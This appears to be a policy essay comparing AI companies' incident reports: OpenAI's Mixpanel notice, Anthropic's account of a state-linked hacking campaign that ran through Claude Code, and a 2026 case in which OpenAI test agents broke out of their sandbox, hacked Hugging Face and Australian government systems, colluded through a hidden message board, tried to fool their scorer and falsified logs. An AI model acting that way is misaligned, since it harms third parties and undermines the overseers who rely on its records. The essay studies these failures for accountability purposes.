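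OpenAI responded differently when an intrusion involved customers' data. *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes an attack on Mixpanel, which analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had copied some of its data, and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

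The data included API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and browser and operating system details. OpenAI said that no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details were exposed. It warned users that attackers could use the exposed details to make phishing messages more convincing, and said it had stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI published this information, which is what users most need to know, soon after it received the dataset.

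The notice gives much less detail about causes than the March 2023 report. OpenAI stressed that the attacker hadn't breached its own systems, and it could hardly give a full technical account of Mixpanel's. But it didn't say how many people were affected, when Mixpanel had first warned it, or why it had been sending users' names and email addresses to an analytics company. Sending that data was the contributing factor most clearly within OpenAI's control.

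## Anthropic's espionage report of 2025 and the attribution of attacks

OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum private, partly because its executives had decided that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Anthropic, by contrast, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025, accusing a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it has observed abusing AI.

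### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic, the attackers used Claude Code to automate much of the work of breaking into networks and stealing data. The company counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It detected the attackers in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its findings about seven weeks later.

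Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an otherwise careful article, opens by claiming that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations. SC Media estimated the success rate at 10–17%, which would be three to five organisations. It said such a low rate could mean either that the targets were well defended or that the AI-driven approach didn't work very well.

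Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the doubts about it. One problem is that the figure is a share of "tactical" work in the full report, but a share of the whole campaign in a summary that Anthropic published under the same title. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people had done. If the tactical work took 100 hours and Claude did 85 of them, but people spent another 100 hours on the framework, Claude's share of the campaign would be only about 43%. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented them.

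Anthropic corrected the summary the day after publishing it, changing Claude's request rate at the peak of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of perhaps a thousand. The error matters because Anthropic argued in the full report that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". A person can't type several requests a second, but an ordinary script can send them. The speed therefore shows that the attackers had automated the work, but not how much of the judgement they had left to Claude.

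### How investigators attribute an attack

Attribution is the finding that a particular person, group, state or system carried out an attack. Investigators usually start by working out which accounts and machines belong to the same operation. They then try to find out who and where the operators are, and finally who employs or directs them. Investigators may learn little about the employer even from good evidence of an operator's location.

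The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein described part of Anthropic's reasoning to CyberScoop. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described more at a congressional hearing on 17 December. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records the hearing.

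Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. This overlap is potentially the strongest evidence, because other security companies keep records of the servers such groups use. But groups can share or rent servers, and Anthropic published no details that could be compared with those records. Klein also thought the targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. That is weaker evidence, since many governments and criminals would like access to banks and technology companies.

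The rest of the public evidence concerned working habits. The operators mostly worked from 9 to 6, took lunch breaks, had weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday, which neither Klein nor Graham named. China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, so the holiday is the strongest of these clues to the operators' location. None of these habits distinguishes a government employee from an office worker at a private company.

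Clues such as office hours, lunch breaks and free weekends can look stronger together than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think the group is as likely as not to work for the Chinese state, and that each of these three clues is three times as likely if it does. If the clues were independent, they would raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But anyone with an office job in that time zone would show all three, so they should count as one clue, which raises the odds to only 3 to 1, or 75%.

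Anthropic's summary expresses the finding "with high confidence". Intelligence agencies use this phrase to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, which can still be wrong. The full report and two statements at a congressional hearing sounded more certain than the published evidence allowed. The report omits the phrase and states that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored it. At the same hearing Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, said that "the Chinese government" had just attacked the United States, although Anthropic had identified no American target by name.

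Klein said he couldn't divulge everything that pointed to China. Companies often have good reasons for this. Attackers who learn which mistake exposed them can avoid repeating it, a government or another company may have supplied evidence in confidence, and detailed logs can identify victims. Legal privilege can be another reason. The undisclosed evidence may well be stronger than the evidence about lunch breaks, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

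Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. Graham used the campaign in his written testimony to argue for keeping advanced AI chips from China, a policy that Anthropic favours. That interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, but not to think the attribution false. To announce the attribution, the company also had to admit that spies had used its product.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they had wanted Washington to notice. Graham's explanation was that American models were the best available. Later cases make the choice look less strange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that also ran much of its work through Claude.

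That later report also shows that locating operators is different from identifying their sponsor. It describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who spied on foreign governments. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The documents they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic did not say that the state had sponsored them. Anthropic also wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. In 2025 it had described GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". Those qualities are now weaker evidence of state involvement, though Klein's evidence about infrastructure doesn't depend on them.

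### What other defenders could use

An *indicator of compromise* is a trace of an intruder that other defenders can search for, such as a network address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If Anthropic had published an address the attackers used, a hospital unconnected to the company could have searched its own network records for it. A match wouldn't prove a break-in, because addresses get reassigned, but the hospital would know where to look.

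Anthropic's 2025 report contains no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' IP addresses or fingerprints of their tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it had no "actionable intelligence" and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Beaumont's second point slightly weakens his first, because if the attackers used common tools, fingerprints of those tools would have added little. The IP addresses could still have been useful.

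Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she complained that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. She wanted Anthropic to publish prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic had reason to withhold the prompts because they could have helped the next attacker. It could have published failure rates with much less risk, and they would have helped settle the argument about autonomy.

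Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham added that the recipients included other AI developers. Private sharing lets a company warn others without showing the attackers what it knows, which matters most while an investigation continues. But it excludes everyone without an agreement, and small organisations are the least likely to have one.

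Protecting victims is a good reason not to name them, but a weaker reason for withholding every address two months after Anthropic had banned the accounts, when the attackers already knew they had been caught. By September 2026 the company had changed its practice. Its report of that month lists indicators for several groups, including addresses and Telegram chat identifiers. For the suspected Russian group, it also names the malware and cites a Microsoft report on one of the methods, which readers can compare with Anthropic's account. This doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely have done the same for GTG-1002, since some cases are more sensitive than others, but it weakens any general objection to publishing indicators.

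### China's answer and the lack of corroboration

The day after Anthropic made the accusation, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about it. Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed "groundless accusations" made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). A government would probably say this whether or not it was responsible, so his denial is weak evidence either way. But Lin was right that the report had offered no public evidence linking the group to China.

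American politicians mostly accepted the finding. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) repeated Anthropic's "high confidence" assessment, and Senators Hassan and Ernst relied on the company's account in a letter urging the National Cyber Director to act. Neither document added evidence. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus", but its list of techniques also follows Anthropic's account.

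The campaign appears in congressional documents and a respected reference work, but all of them rely ultimately on Anthropic's account. No victim has come forward in any of them, and no agency has described evidence of its own. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" without naming China. This may mean that the company no longer has high confidence in its attribution, or it may just be its usual wording, since it uses "suspected" for other state groups in the same report.

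### The attacker as the cause

Anthropic was right to describe the attackers as hostile, since a blameless postmortem's assumption of good faith doesn't extend to spies. But the attackers' intentions don't explain why the defences failed. In James Reason's terms, a spy looks for holes the defender has left, and only the defender can explain why they were there.

The table compares what Anthropic disclosed about its own part in the report with what Graham added a month later.

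| Part of a postmortem | Report, November 2025 | Testimony, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | Not given | Within two weeks before detection |
| Detection | The "sustained nature of the attack" triggered it | An automated system raised an alert, and people then investigated |
| Reason for the delay | The attackers deceived Claude | The attackers deceived Claude and concealed their activity |
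| Finished remedies | Banned accounts, improved classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use) | The same, plus details of sharing with other AI developers |
| Unfinished remedies | Early detection systems, new ways to investigate large attacks | The same, with no dates |

Anthropic described its safeguards as "generally effective". It came closest to admitting a failure when it wrote that the attackers had managed to "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign". It didn't say how many accounts the attackers used, whether its systems had raised earlier alerts that nobody followed up, or which of the new measures would have caught them sooner.

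At the hearing, Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks and what Anthropic had learned. Graham said that the company had "ultimately" detected and disrupted the attack, then described how sophisticated and well resourced the attackers were. That description explains why the attack was hard to detect, but not whether Anthropic's monitoring had performed as designed or whether the company had already known of the gap.

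A two-week delay could allow an automated operation to attempt dozens of break-ins, while a human team would have attempted only a few. In the report's examples, one stage of an intrusion took Claude one to four hours and a later stage took two to six, so the two together took three to ten hours. If the operators kept to office hours, two weeks gave them ten nine-hour days, enough to complete both stages between 9 and 30 times. They also attacked several targets at once.

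Describing the attackers as formidable also makes the delay easier to excuse. Anthropic called the operation "highly sophisticated", but it also wrote that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools and put their effort into connecting them. Both descriptions can be true, since connecting the tools may have taken real skill. However, a reader who sees only the first will expect less of Anthropic's monitoring than one who sees both.

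Security limits what a developer can admit. If Anthropic had published exactly which alarm caught the attackers and which ones they had avoided, it would have helped later attackers evade detection. Publishing the length of the delay carried no such risk, as Graham showed by disclosing it to Congress. Anthropic could probably have safely published the number of accounts and the number of missed alerts too.

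Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security, gave a similar account at the same hearing. In his spoken statement, he said Google had found malware that uses language models to rewrite itself while running. He then described Google's defensive tools, including one that repairs vulnerable code, but mentioned no weakness in Google's own controls. The omission is weak evidence, because few executives would volunteer a failure in a five-minute statement to Congress.

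Anthropic's September 2026 report is better, but it mostly follows the same pattern. The company gave far more technical detail about the attackers than it had in 2025, but it covered its own response to the Changsha group in a single sentence about banning accounts and adding monitoring. One of that group's workflows had produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been using Claude before the ban. A developer can focus on the attacker in this way only when the attacker is an outsider, which was not the case for OpenAI in July 2026, when it traced an attack on another company to its own models.

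## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and its three accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some of the safeguards it applies for customers, but OpenAI says nobody directed the agents to attack another company. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research each published an account.

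### From an unknown agent to OpenAI

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
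| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds two updates to its statement |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects its reconstruction |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team publish full reports |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role in the intrusion partly by luck. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and this activity had played no part in the intrusion. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name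 of an OpenAI server.

This attribution is much stronger than the one Anthropic published in 2025, because two companies had separately gathered evidence that matched, and a company has little reason to accuse itself falsely. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its monitoring detected the attack on Hugging Face as it happened.

OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes the victim sound like a collaborator. It also said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without giving a date. That was true of the activity on its own network, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack before Hugging Face did. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity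 stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, at first praised OpenAI's collaboration. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day, Delangue called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release details of the hack for others to study.

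In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI blamed the intrusion on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a future product. In an update on 28 July, it clarified that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. Unlike the update, the technical report also states that some of the agents attacking OpenAI's own network on 19 July were running a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, the company's next product.

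### What the agents were after

In July OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. One day after connecting them to the intrusion, it said that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Hugging Face's reconstruction also contained strong claims about answer keys. On 30 July Hugging Face replaced them with a more cautious statement about apparent connections, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

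The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. To prove that it has exploited the flaw, the agent must retrieve a hidden string of characters called a *flag*. The investigators found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. However, the agents had read the research paper describing the test, and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag.

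Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The percentages are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely and thought the two motives often overlapped.

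In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains this and says that the agents' efforts did not raise their scores. But the technical report OpenAI published the same day still mostly describes agents looking for solutions online.

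The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If a model was searching for answers, the developer can hide them better, but that doesn't address a model that tries to deceive whoever is checking its work. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contained successful small-scale falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but human investigators must rely on the same records.

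### Three accounts compared

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' position | Victim, with contributions from OpenAI | Developer of the agents, advised by outside lawyers and security experts | Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist |
| Scope | The intrusion into its systems | Events from April to July, lessons and planned changes | The agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July |
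| Evidence | Traces on its own systems | Its own logs and models' records, plus Hugging Face's findings | About 1,300 agents' records and 1.2 million message entries, all from OpenAI |
| Main gap | The agents' reasoning, which it couldn't observe | Why staff let the tests continue in June | OpenAI's safeguards, its response and how training produced the behaviour |

Hugging Face was in the best position to describe what the agents had done on its systems. A Fortune writer (2026) thought its 23-page report resembled a science-fiction novel. But Hugging Face made mistakes when describing other organisations. Its edits of 30 July clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's tests, and that an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems the agents used. Correcting these errors within three days mattered because such errors can damage a bystander's reputation.

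OpenAI had by far the most evidence, and its account covered the longest period. The company said its agents had run code on 41 components of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. It also traced the behaviour to training, which neither of the others could do.

Wijk and colleagues show the scale of the agents' cooperation most clearly. They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant all the agents to work separately. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

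The three accounts share many sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report and drew on the outside investigation for its own. Wijk and colleagues got their data from OpenAI and took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. The most useful confirmation comes from the evidence Hugging Face collected before it knew whose agents were involved.

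### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised by leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. The team also noticed forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

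The agents' activity knocked the service offline on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet the next day.

OpenAI's sentence about the on-call staff follows blameless practice by giving a role but no name. But it doesn't explain why the decision made sense at the time, which Allspaw would have wanted it to do. There may have been good reasons. Suspicious traffic is normal during a hacking test, and the responders may have seen no sign of harm outside OpenAI or had no authority to stop another team's research. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI needs better alarms, better training for responders, or a rule that lets them overrule researchers.

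OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why news of the message board never reached the company's leaders. Its responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the investigation of the outage began. Yet OpenAI says that when it dealt with the outage on 5 and 6 July, the board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages, but those leaders didn't know that the agents had been cooperating and might do so again.

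The alert is also easy to miss. OpenAI left it out of its summary and out of the technical report's table of nearly 70 key events. The table covers "technical" events, but it also includes what responders did on 5, 6 and 19 July, so its scope doesn't seem to explain the omission.

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August also differ by one important word. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have". "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible. By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it fell short, which would make the summary more useful to a plaintiff.

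OpenAI also disclosed that outside lawyers had helped with the response and that it had retained experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist those lawyers. Capital One had a similar arrangement when it tried to keep its investigators' report confidential. OpenAI says CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI's report doesn't include CrowdStrike's own conclusions. There is no evidence that the lawyers chose the word "could" or kept the reasons for the June decision out of the report, though a company expecting lawsuits has an incentive to do both.

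The most relevant remedy reverses the default in June. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has also promised to define who can halt or restart a test, which suggests that this had been unclear. It gives no deadline for finishing the new procedure.

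OpenAI makes a bolder claim for its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of 27 June showed.

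The company says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. It has therefore explained the agents' behaviour in far more detail than its employees' decisions. That makes it hard to assess the House Democrats' later allegation that staff had warned executives about poor monitoring.

### Can a model be to blame?

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes to OpenAI the claim that its models "went rogue", but the company's statement didn't use that phrase. "Rogue" suggests a disobedient employee and invites readers to ask whether the model deserves blame.

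David Marx's version of just culture would call for disciplining a human employee who reasoned the way these agents did in writing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to join in, so refusal was possible.

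Discipline is meant to influence the choices of the person punished and of colleagues who hear about it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it. This keeps people from using the model again, but it doesn't warn other models the way a dismissal warns other employees. Engineers could retrain a model to behave differently, but they would decide what to reward, which again raises the question of their own responsibility. OpenAI can write a useful postmortem without settling whether a model could ever deserve blame.

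In James Reason's terms, the agents committed the active failures, and people created the latent conditions. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. The company had also given the agents shared credentials for the service that became their message board, and it ran the tests without the monitoring it used on most of its internal coding agents.

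Many of the tasks were probably also impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700). Impossibility may not be the only cause of the cheating, since agents on hard tasks also worked longer and had more time to find the board. But if OpenAI knew before July that so many tasks were impossible, it was giving highly persistent agents many tasks that they could complete only by cheating.

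OpenAI prefers to call the behaviour *misaligned*, meaning that the agents acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Like "human error", the term labels the behaviour without explaining it. OpenAI also identifies four patterns behind the incident that engineers can test for and train against: cheating for reward, persisting on apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

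The word becomes an excuse when it draws attention away from the people who set up the test. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination of events may have been rare, but agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models generally tended to do so. OpenAI had also repaired a serious compromise of the same service days before the attack.

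Stressing that the agents acted without direction may help OpenAI legally. Hutchins pointed out that hacking law depends on *knowingly* breaking in, and OpenAI apparently did not intend to attack Hugging Face. Lack of intent is a weaker defense against a negligence claim, where the missed warnings would matter more.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. In METR's edition of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as working under contract to METR, so the two organisations supplied one team rather than two checks.

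The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one of them, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data the investigators saw was from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and its planned remedies. Although the alert of 27 June fell within the period, the questions did not cover the decision to let the test continue.

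OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In return, they could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge, and they said it had not.

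The investigators themselves disclosed most of the facts that count against calling this work independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence and could edit the result. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the main model, and the nine people they interviewed in depth were researchers. METR's future work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators admitted that worry about deterring other developers from inviting them in had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

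The records were too long for three people to read in the time available, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

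Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and they have a reasonable case. OpenAI gave outsiders unredacted records within weeks of the attack, and kept supplying more when they found the data incomplete. After the second visit, the team estimated that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI's own check put at about 30%. By the end of the third visit, they had a little over 90%. The extra records showed that agents had successfully falsified some of their logs, which the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after two days. The investigators also published an explanation of the motive that contradicted OpenAI's first statement.

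The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions, but they weren't free to choose their questions, which makes their work a poor precedent for scope, though a good one for access to evidence. The investigation also depended on employees who were willing to help, including Korbak and Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed.

### What a public investigator could do

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the TWA crash of 1974, has powers that METR and Redwood lacked. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator. The Board chooses its own questions and can subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines, manufacturers and unions help gather facts because they know the equipment, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The Board writes its own findings.

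The NTSB also controls what those companies may release during an investigation, whereas OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish. In 2024 the NTSB sanctioned Boeing for giving reporters non-public details about a panel that had blown out of an airliner in flight.

The NTSB looks for a probable cause and doesn't assign legal liability. Federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. This protection makes it easier for the Board to write that someone "should" have acted. The Board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

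The former Cyber Safety Review Board was much weaker. President Biden ordered its creation within the Department of Homeland Security in 2021, and its members came from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

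The Cyber Safety Review Board had no legal force, but it showed the value of persistent outside questioning. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email, and Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they had obtained the key. Microsoft told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct its public post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In its report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. METR and Redwood's terms did not allow a comparable judgement of OpenAI.

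Neither the NTSB nor the Cyber Safety Review Board could have investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, since the NTSB deals with transport and the Board no longer had any members. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have obtained the on-call staff's messages and asked them why they let the test continue. An investigator with only the Board's powers could have asked OpenAI the same question and published any refusal to answer. The section on deadlines and duties covers the official inquiries that followed the intrusion.

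Public investigations are usually slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, whereas Wijk and colleagues published about six weeks after the attack. But the NTSB normally issues a preliminary report within about a month, and a public investigator of AI incidents could do the same, leaving its judgements for later. Finding experts might be harder, because few people outside the AI companies can interpret thousands of pages of agents' reasoning, and some of them work at METR and Redwood.

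## Deadlines and duties to report AI incidents

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No one outside the company had known, so the government depended on OpenAI to report the incident.

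### The Medicare portal

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It had trouble finding the figures and got into parts of the Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands there, copied internal files and credentials, and created its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

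OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing older training runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. The review found activity at four Australian agencies, and the cases varied a lot. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

AI Central, a commentary newsletter, wrote that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, counting from the intrusion to the email. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in "mid-August". If that means 15 August, it was unaware of the intrusion for the first 58 days and knew about it for the other 26. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, and a quicker decision would have shortened the second. A rule like the GDPR's, which allows 72 hours from discovery, would have required the email by about 18 August, still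 61 days after the intrusion.

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer no reason to look for incidents, because searching its old logs may turn up some that it then has to report. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching.

The public learned of the Medicare intrusion from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced it on 24 September, two weeks after the government heard of it. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is dated 28 September.

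### The hearing in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person on 6 October to a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare intrusion "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. In ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had seen the intrusion as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which is the kind of explanation Allspaw wanted from engineers. It helps explain why the notice went to a general email address and not to a minister.

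Kwon also blamed the "novelty of this situation", which is less convincing because on 20 July OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents the same day it connected them to that intrusion. But Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in and was investigating. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, apparently knew nothing, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. A victim that doesn't know about a breach needs a prompt warning more than one that does, but it puts no pressure on the company to send one.

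Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information. As an example, he said that the week before the hearing OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours, which he attributed to new monitoring of models during training. Such monitoring lets the company discover an incident soon after it happens, which makes a deadline that runs from discovery much more useful. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

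### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

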